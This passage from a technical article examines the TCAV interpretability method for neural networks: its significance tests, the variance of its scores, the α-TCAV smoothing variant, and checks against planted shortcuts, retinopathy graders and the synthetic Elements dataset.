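The raw derivative preserves such differences in principle, but it wasn't the most accurate method by any of the three measures that Abraham and colleagues used. A simple baseline did better than almost every other method. It predicts the effect of an edit by finding another review whose ratings match those of the edited version, then comparing the model's output for that review with its output for the original.

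The comparison is somewhat unfair to TCAV. A derivative is a rate per unit of distance, and the calculation doesn't specify how far apart good and bad food are in the activations. The derivative is also the same whether the writer made the food better or worse, whereas the baseline uses the direction of the edit, a difference that Abraham and colleagues mention. Still, the sensitivity can't be expected to predict the effect of a particular change.

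### Changing the picture instead of the activations

Suppose someone edits the stripes out of photograph x to get x′. The activations change by δ(x) = f<sub>l</sub>(x′) − f<sub>l</sub>(x), and if the change is small, the logit changes by about the dot product of the gradient and δ(x). TCAV replaces δ(x) with the same CAV for every photograph. But real edits may move the activations of different photographs in different directions, and the CAV may also represent something that the edit doesn't change. *Explaining Explainability* (Nicolson, Schut and colleagues, 2024) points out that if a CAV for one concept also responds to another, the score includes the effect of both without the user knowing.

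To measure the effect of the concept itself, one has to change it in the input. Goyal, Feder and colleagues (2019), in *Explaining Classifiers with Causal Concept Effect (CaCE)*, whose co-authors include Been Kim, the first author of the TCAV paper, define this effect as

$$\text{CaCE}=\mathbb{E}[f(I)\mid do(C=1)]-\mathbb{E}[f(I)\mid do(C=0)]$$

Here f(I) is the network's predicted probability for image I, and E is the average over images. do(C = 1) means adding the concept to the image and changing nothing else. This is not the same as averaging over images that happen to contain the concept, because those images tend to differ in other ways too. For instance, if cars and bicycles often appear together in a collection, the network will predict a higher probability of a bicycle for pictures with cars, even if it ignores the cars.

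Goyal and colleagues trained networks on images in which they controlled how often a concept appeared in each of two classes. One task was to tell horizontal bars from vertical ones, with the colour red as the concept. Another was to tell bathrooms from showers, with an object pasted into some of the photographs as the concept. For these two tasks, they could produce exact pairs of images with and without the concept. A third task was to tell women's faces from men's, with blond hair as the concept, for which they relied on an image generator to change the hair colour.

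| Concept | Share of images with the concept, in each class | Effect of changing it (CaCE) | TCAV score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red bar | 60% and 40% | 0.00 | 0.76 |
| Red bar | 99% and 1% | 0.58 | 1.00 |
| Pasted object | 60% and 40% | 0.13 | 0.723 |
| Pasted object | 99% and 50% | 0.328 | 0.944 |
| Pasted object | 99% and 1% | 0.694 | 1.000 |
| Blond hair | 60% and 40% | 0.049 | 0.755 |
| Blond hair | 99% and 1% | 0.523 | 1.000 |

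Goyal and colleagues conclude that TCAV overestimates the concepts' importance, partly because they read the score as the size of an effect. The TCAV score is a share of images, with a neutral value of 0.5, while CaCE is a change in probability, with a neutral value of 0. A TCAV score of 0.944 therefore isn't an overestimate of a CaCE of 0.328. For the pasted object, the two measures rank the networks in the same order. But the TCAV scores bunch together near the top of their range, and an effect of 0.694 gets nearly the same score as an effect half that size.

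The score of 0.76 in the first row is harder to explain, because changing the bar's colour did not change the network's predictions. Goyal and colleagues suspect that the correlation between colour and class is responsible. The CAV for red may partly represent "horizontal", much as the CAV for the microscope lens could pick up signs of melanoma. Alternatively, the network may have retained a response to colour that was too weak to affect its predictions but positive for three quarters of the images. The sizes of the sensitivities could help to distinguish these explanations, since a weak response to colour would produce values close to zero, while a CAV that had picked up orientation could produce large ones.

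## How can a real effect be told from chance?

A TCAV score of 0.8 for stripes means little if pictures with nothing in common would score about as high. Even two sets of random pictures give a CAV, because their average activations are never exactly the same. Nearly every zebra photograph then has a positive or negative sensitivity to that CAV, so the user still gets a score.

A random CAV's score can be far from 0.5. The same CAV is used to compute every zebra photograph's sensitivity, so if the photographs' gradients point in similar directions, most of the sensitivities have the same sign. If the gradients were all identical, every random CAV would score either 0 or 1. A single score of 0.9, or even 1, is therefore weak evidence of a real effect.

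Scores from many random CAVs average 0.5, provided that no sensitivity is exactly zero. This is because swapping the two random sets reverses the CAV, which turns a score of 0.9 into 0.1, and both assignments are equally likely.

### A t-test against 0.5

Kim and colleagues therefore train many CAVs for the same concept, typically 500, each against a new batch of random pictures. They expect a meaningful concept to give consistent scores, and they check this with a two-sided t-test. If s runs give scores with mean T̄ and standard deviation d, the test statistic is

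$$t=\frac{\bar T-0.5}{d/\sqrt{s}}$$

The denominator is the standard error, which estimates how far the mean of s independent runs typically falls from the long-run mean. For example, 25 runs with a mean of 0.8 and a standard deviation of 0.15 have a standard error of 0.03, so the mean is ten standard errors from 0.5. The p-value is the probability of a distance at least this large if the long-run mean were 0.5. The test is two-sided because a concept may raise or lower the logit.

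Kim and colleagues also apply a Bonferroni correction, which divides the p-value threshold by the number of hypotheses. They use two, so the usual threshold of 0.05 becomes 0.025. That is lenient for anyone who runs many tests. Testing 20 concepts on ten classes at five layers takes 1,000 tests, and about 25 of them would be significant at 0.025 even if no concept had any effect. Correcting for all 1,000 would lower the threshold to 0.00005.

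In practice, the number of runs can be far below 500. The example call for the original TCAV code on PyPI, the public index of Python packages, sets the number of random experiments to two. Two runs are enough to show that the code works but too few for a useful significance test. For example, a t-test of the scores 0.8 and 0.9 against 0.5 gives a p-value of about 0.09, even though the scores are close together and well above 0.5.

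### Comparing with random concepts

Later work usually compares a concept's scores with those of random concepts instead of the fixed value of 0.5. Nicolson and colleagues train 30 CAVs per concept, using the same concept pictures but a different random set each time. They then make random CAVs by contrasting pairs of random sets, and compare the two groups' mean scores with Welch's t-test, which allows the groups to have different variances. They count a concept as meaningful if the p-value is below 0.01, a stricter threshold chosen to reduce false discoveries. The Captum software supports the same approach, and its image tutorial and its text tutorial, *TCAV NLP*, both import a two-sample t-test. Similar comparisons are also used outside TCAV. A catalogue of evaluation methods from DFKI, a German research centre for AI, lists testing explanations against random or naive baselines as a common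 strategy.

Nicolson and colleagues found that the random CAVs' mean score was often very close to 0.5, in which case the choice of baseline hardly matters. It can matter if many sensitivities are exactly zero. Suppose the gradient at some layer is zero for 30 per cent of the zebra photographs. These never count as positive, so random CAVs average 0.35. A concept that averages 0.45 would then look like evidence against zebra if tested against 0.5, although it raises the logit more often than random directions do. Testing against the random CAVs' mean avoids this error, so it seems the better default.

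### The runs share their concept pictures

Both versions of the test treat the concept pictures as fixed rather than as a sample. A user with 50 striped pictures uses the same 50 in every run and changes only the random ones. The p-value therefore reflects how much the score depends on the choice of random pictures, but not how much it would change with 50 other striped pictures, however many runs there are.

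A t-test over repeated runs can find a meaningless concept significant if the concept's images stay the same in every run. Suppose the "concept" is 50 random photographs, and each run uses the difference of means between them and 50 new random photographs. The sensitivity of a given zebra photograph is positive if the fixed photographs have a higher average along its gradient than the new ones. If the fixed average lies at the 80th percentile of the averages that 50 random photographs can produce, the sensitivity is positive in about 80 per cent of runs. Any percentile is equally likely, so the long-run score for this photograph could be anything between 0 and 1. With 500 runs, a t-test can distinguish a long-run score from 0.5 if it is more than about 0.05 away, so it would declare the concept significant about nine times out of ten. With 30 runs, it would still do so roughly two times out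 of three.

Random CAVs made from many different pairs don't fully solve this, because their mean score is close to 0.5 while the concept's mean still reflects the chance features of its one set of photographs. A fairer comparison treats random concepts like the real one. The user draws, say, 99 random sets of 50 photographs, runs each against the same series of negative sets, and averages each set's scores. If the stripes average is further from 0.5 than all 99 random averages, the p-value is 1 in 100. This takes 100 times as many CAVs, which is practical when they are computed by difference of means. Even then, the striped pictures may differ from random ones in something other than stripes.

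A large number of runs also makes tiny deviations from 0.5 statistically significant. Suppose the scores average 0.515 with a standard deviation of 0.1. The p-value is about 0.4 with 30 runs and about 0.001 with 500, although the concept is equally unimportant in both cases. Since the user chooses the number of runs, and more runs require only computing time, a p-value should be reported with the mean score, its spread across runs and preferably the sizes of the sensitivities.

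A result that is significant in one network may not hold in another copy of it. *Can We Trust Concept Based ECG Explanations* is a case study of networks that detect atrial fibrillation, an irregular heart rhythm, from electrocardiograms. It examined nine combinations of a concept and a depth in the network, across five models with the same architecture but different random starting weights. Three combinations gave consistent results, two were inconclusive, and four showed signs that the concept's direction of influence was unstable. This instability matters more for claims about how such networks generally detect the condition than for an audit of one particular model, because two copies may have learned different things.

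### How fast does the variation shrink?

Wenkmann and Garreau worked out how the variation depends on the number N of random examples in a run. They keep the concept set fixed and measure a CAV's variance as the sum of the variances of its entries. For logistic regression with a penalty on long weight vectors, they prove that

$$\sqrt{N}\,(v_N-v_\infty)\;\to\;\text{a normal distribution with mean }0\text{ and covariance }\Sigma$$

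Here v<sub>N</sub> is the CAV from N random examples, before scaling to length one, and v<sub>∞</sub> is the vector it approaches. The variance therefore falls as 1/N, so using ten times as many random examples cuts the variance to a tenth and the typical error to about a third. The proof assumes that the CAV converges and derives the rate. It also assumes that the random activations surround the concept set's mean on all sides and don't have very heavy tails. For the difference of means, the result is nearly immediate, because the concept mean is fixed and the other term is an average of N independent examples. A sensitivity is the dot product of the CAV with a fixed gradient, so its variance also falls as 1/N.

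Wenkmann and Garreau checked this on four types of data:

| Data | Models | Concepts |
|---|---|---|
| Photographs | ResNet-50 and other image classifiers | Striped, zigzagged, dotted |
| Census records | Small networks that predict whether income exceeds $50,000 | Male, female |
| Film reviews | A BERT sentiment classifier and SmolLM2, a small language model | Positive, negative and neutral adjectives |
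| Images with text | CLIP and LLaVA-1.5 | The same three textures |

(CLIP has no class logits, so they used the similarity between an image and the phrase "a photo of a zebra".) They varied N from 10 to 300, trained 50 CAVs at each value, and repeated this ten times. They fitted curves of the form a/N + b to the results, where b is the variance that would remain with unlimited random examples. The next table gives the values of these curves for one intermediate layer of ResNet-50.

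| Method | CAV variance, N = 10 | CAV variance, N = 300 | Score variance, N = 10 | Score variance, N = 300 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 0.87 | 0.13 | 0.0053 | 0.0015 |
| SVM | 0.79 | 0.50 | 0.0048 | 0.0031 |
| Difference of means | 0.73 | 0.035 | 0.0046 | 0.0005 |

If CAV variance fell exactly as 1/N, it would drop by 97 per cent between N = 10 and N = 300. It drops by 95 per cent with the difference of means, but by only 37 per cent with the SVM. The SVM result counts against the claim that 1/N is universal, and it matters because the SVM is the default in the original code.

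Wenkmann and Garreau conclude that the variance of the TCAV score often stays roughly constant even so, mainly because of borderline inputs like the fourth of the five zebras in the earlier example. Their signs can flip together, so the flips don't average out over a large class. If 20 of 100 photographs are borderline, the score has a standard deviation of about 0.02 when their signs flip independently and 0.1 when all 20 flip together.

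The fitted curves suggest that borderline inputs are only part of the explanation. With the SVM, the CAV's own variance levels off, which probably accounts for some of the variation in its score. With the difference of means, the score's variance falls by about 90 per cent in the table. Similarly, at one layer of the BERT classifier, the fitted score variance levels off at 0.023 (a standard deviation of 0.15) for logistic regression and at practically zero for the difference of means. But the difference of means doesn't remove the variation everywhere, since at the first layer of the income network the score's standard deviation still levels off at about 0.14.

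In further tests on the income network, stronger regularization made CAVs more stable, while the classifier's random starting point had little effect. Results differed considerably between layers, so Wenkmann and Garreau advise users to recalculate the number of examples for each new network or layer.

They also varied the number of concept examples, drawing subsets from one pool. Larger subsets generally gave more stable CAVs and sensitivities, but the scores were again less predictable. Adding random pictures can't remove the uncertainty that comes from the concept pictures. For example, suppose activations along some gradient have a variance of 1 in both sets. With 50 concept and 50 random pictures, a sensitivity computed from the difference of means has a variance of 1/50 + 1/50 = 0.04. With 500 random pictures the variance is 0.022, and with infinitely many it is still 0.02.

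### Averaging over runs

Since the score may stay noisy however large N is, Wenkmann and Garreau recommend multi-run TCAV for anyone who needs a stable score. The user divides the random pictures into s batches, trains one CAV on each, and averages the s scores. If the runs are independent, the average has 1/s of the variance of a single run. They tested this with 2,000 random images, which they divided into more and more batches, and the variance of the average fell as expected. (The runs are independent only for a given concept set, so the earlier problem remains.)

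A low-variance estimate can still be inaccurate, however. For example, a method that always returned 0.5 would have no variance. With a fixed supply of pictures, using more batches makes each one smaller, so each CAV is noisier and produces more wrong signs, which pull the average towards 0.5. *α-TCAV* criticises multi-run TCAV for this reason and proposes computing one CAV from all the pictures, then counting uncertain signs as partial votes.

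### Replacing the sign with a probability

For one input, *α-TCAV* treats the sensitivity S as a normally distributed quantity. Its mean μ is the true sensitivity and its standard deviation τ reflects the choice of pictures for the CAV. The standard score gives the input a vote of 1 if S is positive and 0 otherwise. *α-TCAV* replaces this with

$$\Phi(\alpha S)$$

where Φ is the normal distribution function, the probability that a standard normal variable is below a given value. Φ(0) is 0.5, Φ(1) is about 0.84 and Φ(−1) about 0.16. The number α sets the steepness of the curve. As α grows, the vote approaches the ordinary sign, and as α approaches zero, every vote approaches 0.5.

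The paper derives two values for α. The calibrated choice is 1/τ, which measures the sensitivity in units of its uncertainty. The vote is then the probability that the true sensitivity is positive, given the observed one and assuming all true values were equally plausible beforehand. This probability equals one minus the p-value of a one-sided test, so it has the same weakness when a user tries many concepts, most of which probably don't matter. The other choice, 1/(τ√(s − 1)), gives a flatter curve with the same average as multi-run TCAV with s batches and, under the model's assumptions, a variance that is never larger.

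Suppose an effect is weak, with a true sensitivity 0.4 times its standard deviation τ when the CAV uses all the pictures, and multi-run TCAV divides the pictures into five batches. A single CAV gives the right sign with probability Φ(0.4), or 0.66. With a CAV trained on one batch, the standard deviation is √5 times as large, so the ratio of sensitivity to standard deviation falls to 0.18 and the probability of the right sign to 0.57. The calibrated version's average vote is Φ(0.4/√2), or 0.61.

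| Method | Average vote | Variance | Mean squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sign from one CAV | 0.66 | 0.23 | 0.34 |
| Multi-run TCAV, five batches | 0.57 | 0.05 | 0.23 |
| *α-TCAV*, matched to multi-run | 0.57 | 0.03 | 0.22 |
| *α-TCAV*, calibrated | 0.61 | 0.08 | 0.23 |

The last column follows from the other two and measures the distance from the correct vote, which is 1 because the true sensitivity is positive. Always answering 0.5 would give an error of 0.25, so with such a weak effect a single sign is worse than no measurement. The ranking changes when the effect is stronger. If the true sensitivity is twice τ, a single sign has an error of 0.02 and multi-run TCAV has an error of 0.06, because splitting the pictures weakens evidence that was already clear. The two methods have the same error when the true sensitivity is roughly τ.

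Smoothing reduces the instability at zero but doesn't remove it. If the true sensitivity is exactly zero, the calibrated vote is equally likely to take any value between 0 and 1. Its standard deviation is 0.29, compared with 0.5 for a vote that uses only the sign. Adding pictures doesn't lower this, because τ shrinks and the curve gets steeper. A neutral input therefore gets a vote above 0.9 or below 0.1 in a fifth of samples. With more pictures, the vote would settle at 0.5 only if the curve's steepness were fixed.

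For a whole class, each input needs its own standard deviation, since a noisy CAV affects some gradients more than others. The class score is

$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\Phi\!\left(\kappa\,\frac{S_i}{\tau_i}\right)$$

with κ = 1 for the calibrated version and κ = 1/√(s − 1) for the matched one. An input whose gradient is zero counts as 0.5. The formula for τ<sub>i</sub> involves the covariance matrix of the CAV, which for 100,352 activations would have about ten billion entries. With a difference-of-means CAV there is no need to build it. The user takes the dot product of input i's gradient g<sub>i</sub> with the activations a of every example and calculates the variance within each set:

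$$\tau_i^2=\frac{\operatorname{Var}_C(g_i\cdot a)}{n_C}+\frac{\operatorname{Var}_N(g_i\cdot a)}{n_N}$$

The first term is the uncertainty due to the concept pictures, which the usual t-test leaves out. Including it is an advantage, although the term covers only the uncertainty from drawing more pictures from the same source.

A calibrated class score of 0.8 may mean either that 80 per cent of the zebra images clearly respond positively to stripes and 20 per cent clearly negatively, or that every image has a response so weak that its sign is only 80 per cent certain. A histogram of the individual votes would distinguish the two.

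### The test on bird photographs

*α-TCAV* compares the methods on bird photographs labelled with species and visible attributes. The researchers trained a small classifier on top of a ResNet-18 with fixed weights, three times from different starting points. They chose ten attributes as concepts and ten species as classes. They used samples of 40, 160 and 400 pictures, drawing new pictures and recomputing the difference-of-means CAV 250 times per setting, with five batches for multi-run TCAV.

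The standard score varied most between draws and the matched version least. The matched version's error for whole classes closely followed that of multi-run TCAV, as the theory predicts. For all the methods, the variance of class scores fell as the samples grew, though generally more slowly than 1/N. This agrees better with Wenkmann and Garreau's fitted curves for the difference of means than with their general conclusion that the score's variance stays constant.

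To judge accuracy, the researchers took the correct sign for each input from a CAV computed with a much larger reference collection. They made two of these reference CAVs. The pooled reference used all the pictures with and without an attribute. The balanced reference compared pictures within each species before averaging, because an attribute such as a red breast is more common in some species than in others, and a pooled CAV may partly represent those species. The calibrated version was the most accurate against the pooled reference, while the matched version was generally better against the balanced one. Against the balanced reference, the class-level error of some smoothed scores even rose slightly with larger samples, because the CAV was estimating the pooled direction more precisely, and that direction differed from the balanced one.

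The experiment supports the claims about variance. Its evidence on accuracy is weaker, since agreement with a larger CAV doesn't show that the CAV represents the attribute. The accuracy measure for individual inputs also excluded those for which the reference was uncertain, including the nearly neutral inputs that motivated the method. Smoothing hardly changed the ranking of concepts, so it is of little use to someone who only wants to know which of several clearly different concepts scores highest.

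### Splitting the sample or keeping it whole

The two papers give opposite advice on how to use a fixed supply of pictures. For a stable TCAV score, Wenkmann and Garreau recommend several runs with modest batches, while *α-TCAV* recommends a single CAV trained on all the pictures. The better choice depends largely on how the user computes the score. If the user counts the signs of the sensitivities, a single CAV can turn a weak effect into an extreme score in either direction, and averaging over runs protects against that. If the user computes the uncertainty of each sensitivity, splitting the pictures into batches only makes the CAVs noisier, and the matched version of *α-TCAV* gives the same average with less variance and less computation.

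*α-TCAV* also models multi-run TCAV as dividing both the concept pictures and the random ones among the runs, whereas Wenkmann and Garreau, like Kim and colleagues, reuse the whole concept set in every run. With 50 striped pictures, 500 random ones and again a variance of 1 along the gradient, a single CAV trained on all the pictures gives the sensitivity a variance of 0.022. If the random pictures are split into five batches of 100, each run has a variance of 0.03 when it reuses all 50 striped pictures, and 0.11 when it gets only ten of them. Multi-run TCAV in its usual form therefore pulls scores towards 0.5 much less than the theory in *α-TCAV* implies. But most of the 0.03 comes from the striped pictures, which are the same in every run, so averaging over runs can't reduce that part.

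The two papers agree that someone who needs the direction itself, for instance to change a model's behaviour by altering its activations, should use all the pictures for one CAV. Someone who wants to report a standard TCAV score should average over runs and state the spread. Random pictures are often practically unlimited, in which case the user can keep each batch large and still add more runs. The case for the calibrated version is stronger when striped pictures are scarce, because its τ<sub>i</sub> includes the uncertainty that comes from having so few of them. Finding more striped pictures, preferably from a different source, would help more than either method of counting.

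## What has the test found, and was it right when the answer was known?

A TCAV score can be stable and significant but still wrong about what a network relies on, so checking it requires independent knowledge of what the network uses. In 2018, Kim and colleagues tried to obtain this knowledge by writing captions in photographs of zebras, cabs and cucumbers, so that a network could learn to classify by the picture, the caption or both. A noise level p set the proportion of captions that were random words such as "rabbit". At p = 0, every captioned cab had the word "cab" on it. At p = 0.3, about 30 per cent of the captions were random, and at p = 1 all of them were.

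They trained four networks, each at a different noise level, and tested them on photographs without captions. They interpreted accuracy that stayed high as a sign that the network relied on the picture, and a drop in accuracy as a sign that it relied on the caption. They then computed TCAV scores for two concepts per class. The image concept was defined by the class's own photographs, and the caption concept by captions surrounded by shuffled pixels.

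For cabs, accuracy without captions and the image concept's score were both high at every noise level. For cucumbers, both increased with the noise level. Kim and colleagues call this a close match, but they present it in charts for these two classes, without a correlation or other measure of agreement.

Accuracy on caption-free pictures is also only a rough guide to what a network uses. A network that can recognise a cab equally well from the picture or the word would do well without captions, and would seem to rely on the picture alone. A network trained only on captioned pictures may do badly without captions partly because such pictures are unfamiliar. Pictures with contradictory captions, such as a cab labelled "cucumber", would be a more direct test. The image concept was also an easy one. A direction made from photographs of cabs is close to a direction for the class itself, so we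 would expect the cab logit to rise along it. The experiment shows that scores can change in the right direction when a network's reliance on something changes a lot, but not that they are accurate for a concept like stripes.

### The heatmap study

Kim and colleagues also tested whether people could tell from heatmaps how important the picture and the caption were to a network. They recruited 50 people on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks. Each person judged one network, trained with either fully reliable or fully random captions, and did six tasks, one for each combination of three classes and two heatmap methods. In each task, they looked at four pictures with their heatmaps, then rated how important the picture and the caption each were to the network and how confident they were.

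People identified the more important concept 52 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for guessing. In more than half of the conditions, their ratings of the two concepts either didn't differ significantly or favoured the wrong one. They were very confident in their wrong answers about as often as in their right ones. Whenever one heatmap method led them to the right concept, the other didn't.

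None of the participants saw TCAV results, so the study can't show that TCAV would have helped them. The task also suited TCAV because the experimenters already knew that captions were worth testing.

### Findings in ordinary image classifiers

Kim and colleagues then applied TCAV to GoogLeNet and Inception V3, two image classifiers then in wide use. They mostly used relative CAVs to test colours, textures, objects, gender and race, none of which were among the networks' class labels. Many of the results were expected. Red mattered for fire engines, and Siberian huskies mattered for dogsleds. Stripes mattered more for zebras than the competing textures did, once significance testing had removed a high score for dots at one layer.

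Arms scored higher than the other concepts for dumbbells. Researchers at Google had earlier generated a picture to activate a network's "dumbbell" unit, and it showed an arm holding the dumbbell. That method doesn't require anyone to think of arms in advance, so agreement with it is better evidence than agreement with common sense. But neither method shows how much the prediction would change if the arm were missing from a real photograph.

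The concept "female" was highly relevant to the class "apron", and one race concept to "ping-pong ball", which matched a qualitative finding by other researchers. The signal for race grew stronger towards the output, whereas stripes affected the zebra score in earlier layers. People would most want to act on the findings about gender and race, but these are also among the hardest to interpret. As *Investigating Bias in Image Classification using Model Explanations* (2020) points out, a set of pictures of men may also represent white shirts, offices or a particular ethnicity. A relative score for "female" compares women with men, so it doesn't show whether the wearer matters more than, say, a kitchen in the background.

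In a small extra experiment, Kim and colleagues made a network classify two kinds of images without zebras as zebras with near certainty. Some were essentially random noise, and others were photographs of something else with imperceptible changes. The TCAV scores for both kinds differed from those for real zebras, so the scores reflect more than the predicted class, although they don't claim that this is enough to detect such images.

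### Diabetic retinopathy

Diabetic retinopathy is damage to the retina caused by diabetes. Doctors grade it from 0 (none) to 4 (most severe) by looking for signs such as bleeding and small bulges in the blood vessels (microaneurysms). Kim and colleagues tested a network that assigns these grades to photographs of the retina, and discussed the results with a medical expert. For grade 4, the TCAV scores were high for the relevant signs and low for an irrelevant one.

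For grade 1, a type of aneurysm that is more common in grade 2 also scored fairly high. The network often gave patients grade 2 when the correct grade was 1, and Kim and colleagues consider the score consistent with this error. The expert said she would like to tell the network to give this type of aneurysm less weight for grade 1.

However, the explanation is incomplete. A higher grade 1 logit alone would make the network more likely to grade moderate cases too low, but the reported error is grading mild cases too high. The explanation works only if the same step raises the grade 2 logit even more.

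Storås and Sundgaard (2024), in *Looking into Concept Explanation Methods for Diabetic Retinopathy Classification*, trained a grading network on four public collections and tested six signs. For each sign, they used 45 images that showed it and 20 different sets of 45 that didn't. They balanced the other signs between the two groups so that a direction for bleeding, for example, would be less likely to also represent microaneurysms. Microaneurysms scored highest for grade 1, where the guidelines say they should be the only abnormality. The growth of new blood vessels, which is specific to grade 4, scored highest for that grade.

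The result for grade 2 matched the guidelines less well. Abnormal small vessels within the retina scored highest, although doctors mainly associate them with grade 3. Storås and Sundgaard rechecked the data and found that several grade 2 images did contain these vessels, and that the network had given grade 2 to several grade 3 images. Their explanation is plausible, but they looked for it only after the score hadn't matched the guidelines.

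Agreement with guidelines is weak evidence that an explanation is accurate, because the network may not have learned to follow them. This network was 81 per cent accurate overall, but only 62 per cent when each grade counted equally, so an accurate explanation should probably differ from the guidelines in places. Storås and Sundgaard used a different network and different data, so their study supports the general usefulness of TCAV for this task but doesn't replicate the 2018 result.

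### Uses outside photographs

Later work applied the method to other kinds of data, although some of it uses only the directions, not the score. *Preference Elicitation with Soft Attributes in Interactive Recommendation* (Biyik, Yao and colleagues, 2023) applies CAVs to recommender systems. People often describe what they want using attributes that have no agreed definition, such as how thought-provoking a film is. Biyik and colleagues use CAVs to represent these attributes, then ask users about them as well as about particular items. They judge the method by the quality of its recommendations. Good recommendations show that the directions contain useful information about the items, but they don't test whether TCAV scores are right.

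Wenkmann and Garreau computed TCAV scores for their census data, but they were studying the score's variability. Tables are well suited to checking the score because a concept can be as simple as a value in one column, so a user can change that value and see whether the prediction changes. In *Concept-Based Explanations for Tabular Data*, Pendyala and Choi (2022) used TCAV to build a fairness measure meant to identify the layer whose representations lead to biased predictions. They related it empirically to demographic parity, which requires a model to give favourable predictions to different groups at the same rate. Demographic parity concerns only the predictions, so it offers a check from outside the network, but groups can have different rates of favourable predictions for many reasons other than the network's use of the group.

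*Concept-based Model Explanations for Electronic Health Records* extends TCAV to data that change over time. It tests the extension on intensive-care records and on synthetic data, where the effect of one concept is easier to isolate.

### Planted shortcuts

A more reliable way to know the answer is to plant a shortcut in the training data and confirm that the network uses it. Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues did this in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation* (2022), using X-rays of hands and knees and photographs of dogs. One network estimated bone age from X-rays of hands, and all the training images of children before puberty had a hospital tag. The other shortcuts were a pattern of stripes and a blurred background.

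To measure how much a network relied on a shortcut, they added the shortcut to images that the network hadn't assigned to the shortcut's class, and counted how many it then reassigned to that class. They kept networks that reassigned more than 85 per cent of the images, and compared them with sound networks that reassigned fewer than 10 per cent, whichever shortcut was added. This is a much better check than accuracy on caption-free pictures, because it measures how changing the feature itself affects the prediction.

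When Adebayo and colleagues tested for the tag and the stripes, TCAV revealed the networks' reliance on them. It didn't reliably reveal reliance on blur, even when they tested for it. When they left the shortcut out and compared only the scores for medical concepts, they couldn't distinguish the faulty networks from the sound ones. TCAV didn't wrongly indicate that the sound networks relied on the shortcuts, whereas heatmaps often highlighted a tag that the network didn't use.

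Adebayo and colleagues also ran the kind of user study that was missing in 2018. They asked 200 people, about half of whom had trained a machine-learning model, to rate from 1 (definitely not) to 5 (definitely) whether they would recommend a dog-breed classifier. Only some participants got a warning about possible shortcuts. The table gives the median answers.

| What participants saw | Faulty network, no warning | Faulty network, warning | Sound network, no warning | Sound network, warning |
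|---|---|---|---|---|
| TCAV scores | 3 | 2 | 4 | 3 |
| Heatmaps | 3 | 3 | 4 | 4 |
| Influential training images | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Predictions only | 4 | 4 | 4 | 3 |

Adebayo and colleagues conclude that only people given both the warning and the TCAV scores rejected the faulty network. The medians support this, but people given heatmaps and a warning also rated the faulty network one point below the sound one, the same gap as with TCAV. TCAV may have made people more sceptical in general, as well as helping them tell the networks apart.

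### When the network ignores the concept

The opposite test uses a network that doesn't depend on the concept. In the clearest case, Goyal and colleagues trained a network to classify red and green bars as horizontal or vertical. When both colours were equally common in each class, the network ignored colour, and TCAV gave colour no importance. They then made 90 per cent of the horizontal bars red and 90 per cent of the vertical bars green. With enough training data, the network still made the same prediction when they changed a bar's colour, but the TCAV score for colour was 1.0.

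Their test with coloured digits went better. They trained seven networks on data in which each digit had a typical colour, and varied how closely the images followed that pattern. As the link between digit and colour weakened, the average effect of changing a digit's colour fell from 0.094 to 0.058, and their TCAV measure fell from 0.16 to 0.117. The networks ranked in nearly the same order on both measures.

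The false alarm with the bars doesn't necessarily conflict with the lack of false alarms in Adebayo and colleagues' normal networks. The direction for colour may have captured orientation, whereas a hospital tag has no connection to bone age unless someone adds one to the data.

### Elements

Nicolson and colleagues designed a synthetic dataset called Elements to study such cases. Each image contains several simple objects, and each object has its own colour, brightness, size, shape, texture, texture shift and position. The experimenters choose which combinations may occur and define classes from them, such as "contains a striped triangle". To recognise this class, a network must detect whether the stripes and the triangle belong to the same object, because an image can contain both on different objects.

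The designers' main argument for Elements is that a network can be highly accurate only if it uses the defining concepts correctly, so its accuracy shows what it depends on. Earlier benchmarks made it harder to establish what a network depends on or limited the possible experiments. One pastes objects into real photographs, whose other contents nobody controls. Another renders three-dimensional scenes and takes about four seconds per image, compared with 0.004 seconds for Elements, so producing many versions of a dataset takes much longer.

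In the first version, every combination of colour, shape and texture was equally likely. For the class "striped triangles", only stripes and triangles had high scores across several layers, which is correct. In the second version, triangles were the only shape that could be red, and red then got a high score too. Nicolson and colleagues consider this misleading. They think the network is unlikely to have used red, because it correctly classified all 2,374 test images that contained striped triangles.

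That inference has a gap, because the result shows only that the network didn't need red to recognise a striped triangle. Every red object in this version was a triangle, so the network could also have used red as evidence for a triangle without making a mistake. If the network classified a striped red square as a striped triangle, the high score for red would be correct. Goyal and colleagues' experiment with bars is stronger evidence of a false alarm, because they changed the colour and observed the predictions.

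### Tests from 2025 and 2026

Recent work has mostly used known answers to test the directions, or other methods built on them, and less often to test the TCAV score itself. *Probing the Probes* (2025) collected pictures that a classifier had mistaken for horses and used them to make another "horse" classifier about as accurate as the original. *On the Faithfulness of Post-Hoc Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026) used Elements to evaluate models that convert a trained network's activations into concept values and classify from those. It found that adding concept vectors raises classification accuracy even when the vectors are random, so accuracy doesn't show that the vectors represent the named concepts.

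*E-TCAV* does test the score, but the correct answer is less certain. It uses photographs of celebrities and predicts a low score for neckties in the class "blonde", because about 99.35 per cent of the blonde people in the photographs don't wear one. However, the network may not have learned this correlation. Most people with other hair colours presumably don't wear neckties either, so the absence of a tie is weak evidence of hair colour. If the network ignores ties, a low score would match the prediction and still be wrong. The skin-cancer experiment by Rane and colleagues, which found false alarms, avoids this problem because the artefacts were absent from the network's training data.

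### Which claims have independent support?

Been Kim, who led the 2018 paper, also co-authored the studies by Goyal and colleagues and by Adebayo and colleagues, so neither is fully independent. But both report serious failures of her method, which makes a bias in its favour unlikely. Elements and the second retinopathy study come from separate teams.

The best-supported claim is that the score is usually high when a network depends strongly on a visible feature and the user tests for that feature. The planted tags and stripes support this, as does the first version of Elements. The reverse inference, from a high score to dependence on the concept, is much weaker, especially if the concept tends to occur with the class or with something else the network uses. Gender and aprons are such a pair. Confirming the 2018 finding would require comparing the network's predictions for photographs of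 people in aprons that differ only in the wearer's gender.

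## Does the direction stand for the intended concept?

TCAV uses a CAV as the direction in which a picture's activations would move if the concept were added and nothing else changed. The usual CAV, however, comes from a classifier trained only to tell two sets of pictures apart. The direction that best separates the sets can differ from the direction in which the concept moves the activations, even if the classifier makes no mistakes.

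### Separating pictures and adding stripes

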